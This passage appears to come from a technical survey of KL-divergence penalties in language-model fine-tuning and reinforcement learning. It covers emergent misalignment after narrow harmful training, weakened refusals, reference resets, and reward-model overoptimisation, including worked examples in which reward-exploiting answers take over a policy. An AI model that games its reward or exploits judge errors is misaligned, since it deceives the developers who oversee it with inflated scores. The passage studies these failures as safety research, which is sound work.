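The last three datasets are harmless, but ordinary SFT on two of them clearly damaged the Llama model's refusals. The constraint had little effect on how well the models learned those tasks, except that the Llama model improved less in mathematics. Its accuracy rose from 25.5% to 37.4% with the constraint and to 41.7% without it, so it lost about a quarter of the improvement.

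Both models are more than two years old, and newer safety training may work differently. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared a standard method of training on preferred and rejected responses with a staged version. Averaged over three models, the staged version suppressed unsafe tokens between positions 20 and 100 2.7 times as strongly as the standard method. Protecting the first five tokens would cover less of the safety training in a model trained in stages, although that training should be harder to bypass.

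### KL penalties against emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it respond harmfully to unrelated questions, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may suggest self-harm in reply to an everyday lifestyle question.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested several ways to prevent this during SFT. They trained Qwen2.5 models on subtly harmful answers about code, law, medicine or security. Another model then judged the answers to general questions and to new questions from the training domain. The KL penalty compared the model with its original version on the training examples, with a weight of 0.1. The table gives the share of harmful answers from the 7-billion-parameter model:

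| Training data | General questions, no penalty | General questions, KL penalty | Training domain, no penalty | Training domain, KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% | 0.4% | 51.6% | 25.7% |
| Law | 25.3% | 2.2% | 22.7% | 8.7% |
| Medicine | 19.8% | 1.6% | 51.7% | 35.8% |
| Security | 26.3% | 2.0% | 16.8% | 6.6% |

The penalty removed at least 90% of the general misalignment. In a 32-billion-parameter model trained on bad legal advice, it also cut the rate of general misalignment from 41% to 6%. Each figure comes from a single run.

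The two right-hand columns show how well the model still learned its training data. Harmful answers in the training domain fell by 31% to 62%, much less than harmful answers to general questions, so the penalty didn't slow all learning equally. A lighter penalty of 0.03 left the medical domain unaffected but only halved the general misalignment, while a heavier penalty of 0.3 eliminated the general misalignment and most of the learning.

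Results on harmless tasks were mixed. One test changed the meaning of arithmetic symbols, for example by swapping plus and times. The model solved about 30% of these problems without the penalty and none with it, because the original model gave the correct answers a low probability. On questions in Faroese, a language that rarely appears in training data, the penalty did not lower the score, which was 45% with it and 42% without. When the researchers used GRPO to teach a smaller model school mathematics, a beta of 0.1 lowered accuracy from 91% to 88%, and a beta of 1 lowered it to 61%, below the untrained model's 66%. The researchers did not determine how much a KL penalty would lower performance on realistic tasks.

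*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) found a less favourable trade-off in a Qwen model trained on malicious responses. Raising the penalty weight from 0 to 5 reduced misaligned answers from 30% to 4%, but accuracy on the intended task fell from 99.9% to 87.6%. A more selective method, which penalises drift associated with the unwanted trait only when it exceeds a permitted band, reduced them to 6% with no loss of accuracy.

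Training less can also help. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models. The models that developed it had mastered the intended task first, so stopping early avoided the problem. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, reducing the learning rate to 3% of its usual value removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

The protection a penalty gives may end once the penalty is removed. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, a model trained with a KL penalty learned only the narrow harmful behaviour. When researchers removed the penalty and continued training, the model became generally misaligned.

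### Closeness on which prompts?

Kaczér and colleagues limited how far a model diverged from the original on bad advice, then tested it on general questions. Qi, Panda and colleagues constrained supervised fine-tuning on dialogue summaries, then tested the model on harmful requests. The protection carried over to the test questions in both cases, but no theorem guarantees that it will.

Suppose that a single weight $w$ affects how readily a model complies with any request. The probability of complying is $1/(1+e^{-(w+c)})$, where $c$ is 5 for ordinary requests and −5 for harmful ones. The weight starts at 0. A developer wants fewer needless refusals and trains the model only on ordinary requests, which raises $w$:

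| $w$ | Complies with ordinary requests | KL(new ‖ old), ordinary requests | Complies with harmful requests | KL(new ‖ old), harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.3% | 0 | 0.7% | 0 |
| 5 | 99.995% | 0.0064 | 50% | 1.8 |
| 10 | over 99.999% | 0.0067 | 99.3% | 4.9 |

The divergence on ordinary requests cannot exceed about 0.0067 nats, however large $w$ becomes, because the model already complied with nearly all of them. A penalty measured on those requests is therefore almost useless here. With a reward of 1 for complying and a beta of 0.05, the optimum under the previous section's formula is $w = 20$, where the model complies with practically every harmful request. The same penalty measured on harmful requests would strongly oppose the change.

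Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, make the same objection to relying on KL from the new task. They derive a bound that does apply to an earlier task. For rewards between 0 and 1 and responses of at most $T$ tokens,

$$|\text{change in expected reward}| \le \sqrt{\tfrac{T}{2}\,\overline{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{old} \,\|\, \text{new})},$$

where the bar denotes an average per token over the old model's responses to prompts from the *earlier* task. This is Pinsker's inequality applied to whole responses. With 1,000 tokens and an average of 0.0001 nats, the reward can change by at most 0.22. The same average on new-task prompts would imply no limit at all for the earlier task.

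In their experiments, a 4-billion-parameter model learned five image-reasoning tasks in turn. The table compares its average accuracy on each task just after learning it with the average once it had learned all five:

| Method | Just after each task | After all five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.8% | 40.3% |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 59.3% | 48.5% |
| GRPO, KL penalty on the current task | 58.7% | 52.2% |
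| GSPO | 70.1% | 55.9% |
| Continual Policy Optimization | 69.7% | 67.3% |

Models trained with reinforcement learning again forgot less than those trained with SFT, but they still forgot a lot. The penalty on the current task helped somewhat in this model, though Luo and colleagues found no consistent benefit across three model sizes. Their method, Continual Policy Optimization, penalises changes to the weights that moved most during earlier tasks, and it kept divergence on earlier prompts much lower than GSPO did. Applying the same penalty to randomly chosen weights gave a final accuracy of only 56.2%, so the choice of weights matters. The paper wrongly describes *RL's Razor* as partly crediting a KL penalty. Those experiments used none, but the error doesn't affect the objection about prompts.

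A developer can also preserve behaviour on other prompts by training on the original model's answers to them. Kaczér and colleagues tested this by adding such answers to general prompts, equal to 5% of the training data. Training on samples from the original model reduces KL(old ‖ new) on those prompts, so it acts much like a KL penalty measured on them. General misalignment fell to between 0.8% and 4.5%, and the model learned the training domain as fully as it did without any defence. However, between 9% and 17% of its general answers were incoherent, compared with at most 2.3% under the KL penalty, and the test does not count incoherent answers as misaligned.

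Any such method requires choosing which prompts to protect. Shenfeld and colleagues measured divergence on the new task because a general-purpose model has too many earlier tasks to check.

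## How much improvement does a limit on divergence rule out?

A policy that must stay close to its reference model cannot gain much reward. This limit is mathematical, so it applies to every training algorithm. It matters most for tasks that the reference model almost never solves.

### The largest gain for a given divergence

Suppose that every reward lies in a range of width $W$. Moving probability from the worst responses to the best ones adds at most $W$ for each unit of probability moved, so the gain is at most $W$ times the total variation. Pinsker's inequality then gives

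$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[R] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[R] \;\le\; W\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(\text{new} \,\|\, \text{ref})}.$$

For rewards between 0 and 1, a divergence of 0.02 nats allows a gain of at most 0.1, and 0.08 nats allows at most 0.2. Doubling the maximum gain takes four times the divergence. From 2 nats upwards, the formula rules nothing out, because the gain can't exceed 1 anyway.

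The scores of a reward model often have no fixed range, so they need a different bound. As the section on KL penalties showed, the penalised reward can never exceed $\beta \ln Z$. It follows that for every positive $\beta$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[R] \;\le\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\text{new} \,\|\, \text{ref}) + \beta \ln \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{R/\beta}\big].$$

Suppose that the reference model's rewards are *light-tailed*, which roughly means that extreme values are no more common than in a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. The last term is then at most the reference model's average reward plus $\sigma^2/2\beta$. Choosing the $\beta$ that makes the right-hand side smallest gives

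$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[R] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[R] \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\text{new} \,\|\, \text{ref})}.$$

A divergence of half a nat can therefore raise the reward by at most one standard deviation, and 8 nats can raise it by at most four. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) proves an upper bound that grows with the square root of the divergence, and points out that a better algorithm cannot exceed it. But the bound doesn't explain why rewards in RLHF experiments follow that curve instead of falling well below it.

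If high rewards are more common than in a bell curve, the ceiling can rise in proportion to the divergence itself. For rewards with an exponential distribution, a divergence of 8 nats allows a gain of about ten standard deviations, compared with four for a bell curve.

### The price of a rare ability

Suppose the reference model solves a task with probability $p$. Of all the policies that always solve it, the one that diverges least from the reference model drops every failed response and keeps the relative odds of the successful ones. Each successful response then becomes $1/p$ times as probable as before, so the divergence is $\ln(1/p)$ nats.

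A smaller budget buys only part of the improvement. The table gives the highest success rate that each budget allows:

| Success rate of the reference model | Nats needed to always succeed | Best rate with 0.1 nats | Best rate with 1 nat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.7 | 72% | 100% |
| 10% | 2.3 | 26% | 69% |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 3.7% | 22% |
| 0.0001% | 13.8 | 1.2% | 9.5% |

If one budget covers many tasks, rare abilities do even worse. The best policy under a shared budget is also the best one for some value of $\beta$, so with rewards of 0 or 1 it multiplies the odds of success on every task by the same factor, $e^{1/\beta}$. If the factor is 20, a task with a 50% success rate goes to 95% and one with 10% goes to 69%, but one with 0.1% only reaches 2%. A tight budget therefore most strongly blocks the abilities that were rarest at the start.

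The penalties that developers commonly use are not tight in this sense. With a beta of 0.05, the factor is about 485 million, enough to raise a success rate of one in a million to 99.8%. Training may never reach that rate, because the model has to produce a success before it can learn from one. With 16 responses per prompt, a model that solves a task 0.1% of the time produces at least one success for only 1.6% of such prompts. Training also changes wording, length and format in ways that add divergence but don't help, so the divergence needed in practice is higher than $\ln(1/p)$.

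*From Approximation to Emergence* covers the extreme case, in which the reference model gives a response zero probability. A policy that could produce that response would have infinite divergence from the reference model, so no policy trained with the penalty can produce it. Language models normally give every token some probability, so the penalty for an unlikely response is high but finite.

A divergence penalty doesn't have to penalise a higher success rate. The divergence between two policies has one part for the change in the success rate and another for changes among the successful responses and among the failed ones. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) penalises only differences among correct responses, so the success rate can rise without penalty while the model keeps its existing ways of answering correctly.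 But the method can only compare the models on prompts where the reference model gave at least one correct response, so it can't preserve anything on problems that the reference model never solved.

### Why some recipes dropped the penalty

In March 2025, *DAPO* removed the KL penalty from its recipe for training models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. It argued that RLHF adjusts a model's behaviour without moving it far from where it started, but learning long reasoning can move a model a long way, so the restriction is unnecessary. The restriction might even be counterproductive, because the total divergence can be large in a long response. A response of 10,000 tokens that diverges by 0.01 nats per token diverges by 100 nats in total. If the penalty were subtracted from the reward, a beta of 0.05 would reduce the reward by 5 points, and *DAPO*'s rewards only range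 from −1 to 1.

*DAPO* also needed the penalty's protection less than RLHF does, because it checked final answers against a key instead of using a reward model. Its results don't show how much leaving out the penalty helped, since its comparison of techniques doesn't test that change.

Other developers soon did the same. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a technical report from Nvidia, lists DeepCoder, VAPO and Skywork's open reasoning models as other projects that argued for removing the penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* adds GLM-4.5 and Olmo, and says that such projects generally wanted to let the model move further from its starting point. According to the same paper, Kimi's developers were an exception and kept the penalty in 2025 for stability. Lambert says they had also dropped it by the time of Kimi K3.

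Nvidia's researchers kept a very small penalty, with a beta of 0.0001. They thought the case for removing it often applied to base models, which have had no supervised fine-tuning. *DAPO* started from a base model, but Nvidia started from a model that could already write coherent reasoning. In their experiments, the small penalty slowed entropy collapse and made training more stable. The two positions are compatible, because the divergence needed for a given improvement depends on how often the starting model already succeeds.

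Several recipes from 2026 keep the penalty to protect abilities that the reward doesn't measure:

- *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026) trains a reasoning model against a frozen copy of itself to preserve its general language ability.
- *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), a model for designing catalysts, uses the penalty against degraded language, drifting formats and "exploitative outputs".
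- *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) keeps it in safety training to prevent excessive deviation from the earlier policy.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that when beta is zero, the objective contains only the expected reward and does not refer to the original model, so it does not penalize forgetting.

Direct comparisons suggest that the penalty can lower accuracy considerably when the reward is an automatic check. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* trained two small Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics with a rule-based reward. With a beta of 0.05, the 0.5-billion-parameter model reached 44% accuracy, compared with 52% without a penalty. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the difference was only half a percentage point.

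### Replacing the reference model

A developer who wants both the stability of a penalty and a large improvement can use *reference resets*. At chosen points in training, the current policy becomes the new reference model, which resets the measured divergence to zero.

Suppose that each round between resets reaches its optimum. The first round multiplies the reference probability of a response $y$ by $e^{R(y)/\beta}$ and rescales. The second round starts from this result and multiplies by the same factor again. After $k$ rounds,

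$$\text{best}_k(y) \;\propto\; \text{reference}(y)\,\big(e^{R(y)/\beta}\big)^k = \text{reference}(y)\;e^{R(y)/(\beta/k)}.$$

This is the optimum of a single run with the original reference and a weight of $\beta/k$, the equivalence mentioned earlier. (Here $k$ counts rounds of training, so three resets make four rounds.)

The three-answer example from the section on KL penalties shows how this affects a monitored divergence. The exploit initially makes up 1% of answers and earns the highest reward, and beta is 1 in every round.

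| Round | Share of exploits | KL from latest reference (nats) | KL from original (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 59% | 0.67 | 2.21 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.30 | 4.06 |
| 4 | 99% | 0.05 | 4.51 |

In the last round the policy barely moves from its latest reference, because the exploit has already taken over.

Resets and a smaller beta have the same optimum in theory but give different results in practice. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* found that no fixed beta matched resets on a summarisation task. Lowering beta to $\beta/k$ in round $k$ while keeping the original reference came closer but still fell short. So resets must also change the path of training, and the paper attributes the difference to regions where the reward changes less abruptly.

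### Stalls and resets in long training runs

Nvidia's researchers used resets in prolonged reinforcement learning (ProRL). *Scaling Up RL* describes eight consecutive runs, which took about 16,000 GPU-hours. The starting model had 1.5 billion parameters, and DeepSeek had already trained it to imitate a larger reasoning model. The tasks covered mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles, with instruction following added from the third run.

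The first run went well and then became unstable. When the researchers extended it, validation scores on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, fell sharply. At other times progress stalled while the divergence from the reference model suddenly rose. In response they did a "hard reset", replacing the reference model with a recent version of the policy and clearing the optimiser's state (the running record of past gradients used to set the size of each weight change).

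| Run | What changed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start of training | Improvement, then instability and falling scores |
| 2 | Hard reset, same settings | Scores rose again |
| 3 | Instruction-following tasks added | Responses suddenly grew longer, mainly because the model repeated its answers and didn't stop |
| 4–5 | Penalty for not ending properly | Somewhat shorter responses, then a plateau |
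| 6–7 | Two hard resets, and 32 responses per prompt instead of 16 | Scores and response length rose again |
| 8 | Limit of 16,000 tokens instead of 8,000, and 16 responses again | Small gains in hard mathematics, larger ones elsewhere |

By the end, average scores had risen by 14.7 percentage points in mathematics, 13.9 in programming and 54.8 in logic puzzles. Part of the gain on puzzles came from better formatting. The original model put its answers in a box instead of the answer tags the instructions called for, so it scored badly even on simple arithmetic.

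The second run is the best evidence for hard resets, since the settings stayed the same. But it reset both the reference model and the optimiser's state, and later runs also changed the data, the rewards or the number of samples. The researchers attribute the stalls to the KL term increasingly dominating the loss, which is surprising with a beta of 0.0001. With K3 in the loss, the penalty's gradient on a token is as large as that from an advantage of 1 only if the token is about 10,000 times as probable under the reference model as under the policy. A few such tokens could have caused the stalls, but clearing the optimiser's state may also have accounted for much of the improvement. A run that reset only one of the two would have helped to separate their effects.

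### A ceiling on reward, and resets at fixed intervals

In a more controlled test, *FABSVer* (Pan, Bao and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5 models to solve a mathematics problem and judge their own solution in the same response. A correct solution earned a reward of 1 if the model judged it correctly and 0.5 if it did not, and a wrong solution earned 0.25 if the model recognised it as wrong. Beta was 0.01, and the current policy replaced the reference model at steps 273, 546 and 819, which split training into four rounds. If every round had reached its optimum, the four together would have been equivalent to one run with a beta of 0.0025.

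Pan and colleagues noticed that without resets, reward and divergence both levelled off late in training. They explain this with a theorem:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[R] \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}(\text{new} \,\|\, \text{ref}) + \ln \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{R}\big],$$

which is the inequality from the start of this section with $\beta = 1$. The last term is constant while the reference model stays fixed, so they conclude that the reward is capped once the divergence stops growing.

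The theorem is correct but can't explain much of the plateau. Rewards here lie between 0 and 1, so the last term is never negative. Once divergence reaches 1 nat per response, the ceiling is therefore at least 1, the highest possible reward. A reset also can't raise the ceiling set by the original model, because the theorem still holds with that model as the reference. A reset only removes the penalty on divergence that has already happened.

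The experiment is more informative than the theorem. Pan and colleagues trained each model with and without resets and kept everything else the same. The table gives average scores over five mathematics benchmarks:

| Model size | Solving, no resets | Solving, resets | Judging, no resets | Judging, resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 25.6% | 26.6% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| 3 billion | 33.3% | 33.9% | 70.8% | 77.0% |
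| 7 billion | 42.6% | 44.1% | 71.1% | 73.7% |

Resets helped at every model size, but they raised problem-solving scores by at most 1.5 points, and the 3-billion-parameter model did worse with them on one of the five benchmarks. A fixed reference therefore limited these models' improvement only slightly. The gains from resets might have been larger with a heavier penalty or a longer run.

### How small steps add up

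Resets can let a series of small changes add up to more than the limit allows. The same can happen whenever a developer compares each model only with the one before it.

For an ordinary distance, the direct route from one point to another is never longer than a detour through a third. This is the *triangle inequality*, and KL divergence doesn't obey it. Take a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and shift it by $d$. The divergence is $d^2/2$, so a step of 0.01 nats shifts the curve by about 0.14. After $n$ such steps in the same direction, the total shift is $n$ times as large and the divergence $n^2$ times as large:

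| Steps of 0.01 nats | Sum of the steps (nats) | KL between first and last (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 |

If the curve may also change its width, two steps can go slightly further. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Relaxed Triangle Inequality for Kullback-Leibler Divergence Between Multivariate Gaussian Distributions*, calculated the exact worst case for two steps between bell curves in any number of dimensions. Two small steps of $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ nats can reach about

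$$\epsilon_1 + \epsilon_2 + 2\sqrt{\epsilon_1\epsilon_2} = \big(\sqrt{\epsilon_1} + \sqrt{\epsilon_2}\big)^2,$$

which is four times the size of one step if both are equal. Larger steps do worse. Two steps of 0.1 nats can reach 0.50 nats, and two of 1 nat can reach 8.1. Xiao and colleagues also describe a use in safe reinforcement learning, where researchers extend a safety guarantee for one step to several. For small equal steps, the new bound is half the one they used before.

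The total divergence depends on the direction of the steps as well as their size. A hundred steps of 0.01 nats, all at right angles to one another, move a bell curve only 1 nat from where it started, and steps that reverse each other return it to the start. But a reward that stays the same throughout training tends to reinforce the same changes in every round, so it makes sense to plan for drift in a consistent direction.

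Rare behaviour can become common just as quickly. With a cap of 0.01 nats per update, about 20 updates can raise a response from 0.1% of outputs to 99%. The steps add up to 0.2 nats, but the final policy is 6.8 nats from the first. Total variation, unlike KL divergence, obeys the triangle inequality, so the sum of the steps does bound the total change. But Pinsker's inequality allows up to 0.07 for each of these steps, so after 15 of them the bound exceeds 1, the largest value total variation can take, and no longer rules out any change.

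Limiting how far each model may change from the previous one therefore does not limit how far a series of models can change in total. This is true of updates within a training run, including those that use ratio clipping, and of releases that a company approves because each behaves almost like the previous one.

### When a fixed reference is worth its cost

A guarantee based only on closeness rules out as much improvement as harm. Pinsker's inequality limits gains and losses by the same formula, so under a budget of 0.02 nats, expected reward on a scale from 0 to 1 can neither rise nor fall by more than 0.1. The choice of budget depends on how much improvement the task requires and how far the developer trusts the score.

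A fixed reference makes most sense with a learned reward model, whose scores tend to become less reliable as the policy's outputs move away from those it was trained on. In the school-mathematics experiments of *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking*, replacing the rule-based reward with a small language model as judge reversed the result for the larger model. Its accuracy fell to 2% without a penalty but reached 56% with one.

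A fixed reference also rules out little improvement if the model already does the task fairly often, since going from 50% to 100% requires a divergence of only 0.7 nats. For a hard task with a trustworthy verifier, the argument for a fixed reference is much weaker. The remaining reason to use one is to protect abilities outside the task, and a penalty measured on the training prompts does that unreliably, as the previous section showed.

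A moving reference can still keep training stable, because it slows each stage. But it loses the protection the original model provided, because a reset returns the measured divergence to zero without making the reward model more accurate on the new outputs. The developer can fix this by collecting new preference labels on the current policy's outputs and retraining the reward model at each reset, but this is expensive.

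Resets can also make existing faults harder to remove. In the three-answer example, a policy that never uses the exploit is only 0.01 nats from the original model. If the developer resets the reference after the second round, when 59% of answers are exploits, such a policy is at least 0.88 nats from the new reference, so the penalty discourages the correction. Resetting because validation scores have dropped, as Nvidia did, is therefore safe only if the developer takes the new reference from a version that hasn't already learned the fault.

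Developers who use resets can keep the original model and measure divergence from it as well. The original model only has to score some of the current policy's responses, and the measurement doesn't have to enter the reward. In the fourth round in the table of resets above, divergence from the original model would have been 4.51 nats, when divergence from the latest reference was 0.05.

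## Does staying close to the reference model prevent gaming in practice?

In experiments that track both divergence from the original model and true reward, a KL penalty usually delays gaming but seldom prevents it. Divergence measures how far a policy has moved, but not whether the reward it gained is genuine. With a learned reward model, the true reward typically rises at first and then falls while the proxy reward keeps rising, a stage researchers call *overoptimisation*.

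### A large reward model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall at OpenAI. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the *gold model*, to label the better response in each of 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised a policy against each smaller model and scored the results with the gold model. The smaller model's score is the proxy reward, and the gold model's score stands in for the true reward.

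They optimised either by reinforcement learning with PPO or by *best-of-n sampling*. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes $n$ responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, without changing the model's weights.

Best-of-n sampling still produces a new policy, with its own divergence from the original. Let $u$ be the share of the original model's responses that a given response outscores. For a single response, every value of $u$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. For the best of $n$, the probability density is $n u^{n-1}$, so a response becomes $n u^{n-1}$ times as probable as before. The divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio. The average of $\ln u$ for the best of $n$ is $-1/n$, which gives

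$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

This is exact if responses never repeat or tie, and an upper bound otherwise. For example, best-of-n changes nothing if the model always gives the same response. The divergence from the reference model is at most 1.8 nats for the best of 16 responses, 5.9 for the best of 1,000, and 10 for the best of 60,000.

### Two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues wrote the gold score as a function of $d$, the square root of KL(new ‖ initial). They set the initial policy's average score to 0 and measured scores in standard deviations. Two formulas fitted the results:

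$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Roughly, $a$ describes the initial gain and $b$ describes how quickly further optimisation erodes it.

Take the curve for reinforcement learning with $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.2$, which are illustrative values. Its slope is $a - b - b \ln d$, which is zero at $d = e^{a/b - 1} = e^{1.5} \approx 4.5$. The true reward therefore peaks at a divergence of about 20 nats:

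| KL from initial policy (nats) | $d$ | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 0.76 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 7.1 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 0.39 |
| 150 | 12.2 | −0.01 |

At 150 nats, all the gains from training are gone. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to zero at twice that distance.

Where the peak falls depends heavily on the reward model. In the reinforcement learning runs, $a$ was about the same for reward models of every size, while $b$ was smaller for larger ones. Lowering $b$ from 0.2 to 0.15 in the example moves the peak from 20 nats to 106, so a divergence that is safe with one reward model can be far too large with another. The peak also depends on the method. Reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement, so divergence doesn't measure how hard a policy has been optimised.

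The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at zero, so it can't be right for very small divergences.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true reward mainly to responses unlike those the reward model was trained on, where its scores stop tracking quality. Random errors in the proxy would not explain the fall. If the proxy reward were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a higher proxy reward would still raise the true reward, though by less. With equal variances, the true reward would rise by half as much as the proxy, on average.

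The gold model makes mistakes too. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the response that a small proxy scored highest out of 10 was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado and had a higher proxy reward but a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole, and the gold model gave it 0.55, more than the correct answer. The experiments measure how far a small reward model departs from a large one, so they don't detect any errors the two models share.

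### What the penalty changed

Most of these training runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, the policy reached a higher proxy reward at any given divergence, but not a measurably higher gold score. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, and the penalty made the policy stop moving sooner, so adding it had much the same effect as stopping an unpenalised run early.

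If this is right, choosing beta amounts to choosing when to stop training, and a developer can't find the best stopping point without some measure of the true reward. The researchers caution that this result may be especially sensitive to training settings. They also noticed that PPO's built-in limit on each update seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit KL penalty did, and they could not explain why.

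### Training on preferences without a reward model

Some methods skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The best known is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). It rearranges the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, so that a response's reward becomes

$$\beta \ln \frac{\text{policy}(y \mid x)}{\text{reference}(y \mid x)}$$

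plus a constant that is the same for every response to the prompt. Training makes this quantity larger for the preferred response than for the rejected one. The KL penalty is thus built into the objective, with beta controlling its strength.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven values of beta, and had GPT-4 compare the summaries with human ones. With all three methods, win rates again rose and then fell as the models diverged further from the reference model. When the constraint was loose, the largest models did best after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest models began to deteriorate almost at once, while the largest ones trained with IPO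 hardly deteriorated.

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. Their best-of-n formula, a quadratic in $d$, did about as well, so the results suggest that win rates rise and then fall but don't establish the exact shape of the curve. Correcting for response length did not remove the decline, so a preference for long summaries can't be the only cause. Rafailov and colleagues point out that gaming is not well defined here, because there is no separate proxy reward to exploit.

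### How much divergence the preference data can support

Gao and colleagues found that more preference data helped, but found no clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. For $M$ comparisons and a divergence budget of $K$ nats, they prove that in a simplified model

$$\text{gain in true reward} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \ln(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

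where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward and $p$ is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

The part with $K$ is the ceiling from the previous section. The part with $M$ comes from counting the responses that the comparisons cover, which number at most $2M$, with about $2pM$ relevant to the prompt. The best of $m$ draws from a bell curve lies at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2 \ln m}$ above the average, and the data can't identify a response better than the best one they cover. The budget should therefore grow roughly as $\ln(pM)$, so doubling the data justifies increasing the budget by only about 0.7 nats.

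To test this, the researchers used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, they scored 8,192 responses and found the $n$ at which best-of-n reached its highest gold score. For the smallest proxy with error-free labels, a curve in $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. Reweighting the responses to imitate a KL-penalised policy gave similar results.

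The new law fit less well when the gold model chose between responses with some randomness, so that the better response was more likely to win but not certain to. This randomness changed about a third of the labels, and the law then explained 95% to 96% of the variation. The paper's headline range of 97% to 99% covers only error-free labels.

The experiments show convincingly that returns to more data diminish fast. They distinguish $\sqrt{\ln M}$ from plain $\ln M$ less clearly, since plain $\ln M$ explained 99.0% in the first test and did slightly better than the new law for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. The theory also assumes that a comparison gives no information about responses outside it, whereas real reward models generalise. Aouad and colleagues trained no policies, and they chose the best $n$ using gold scores, which developers don't have. Their formula is an upper bound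 that levels off, so it doesn't predict how far the true reward falls when a policy goes beyond the budget.

### Avoiding narrow peaks in the reward

If distance from the reference model is a poor guide to gaming, developers could instead limit how sharply the proxy reward changes, as *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* proposes. Suppose two responses differ only in their brackets, but a judge scores one far higher. If true quality changes gradually between similar responses, the judge must be wrong about at least one of them. A policy that relies on such an error would lose much of its reward if its weights changed slightly.

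The method therefore subtracts a multiple of the gradient's squared length from the objective, which favours broad peaks. At each update, the algorithm computes the gradient, shifts the weights slightly along it, and recomputes it on the same responses. The difference between the two gradients shows how to change the weights to shorten the gradient. In one set-up this added 0.09 seconds to each update, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

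The researchers compared this with a KL penalty on three kinds of reward, using Qwen2.5 models. The rows for the learned reward model give win rates against reference answers, as judged by GPT-4.1 Nano. The other rows give accuracy on school mathematics.

| Reward and model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
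| Reward model, 1.5 billion | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Reward model, 3 billion | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Rule-based, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rule-based, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Judge, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Judge, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

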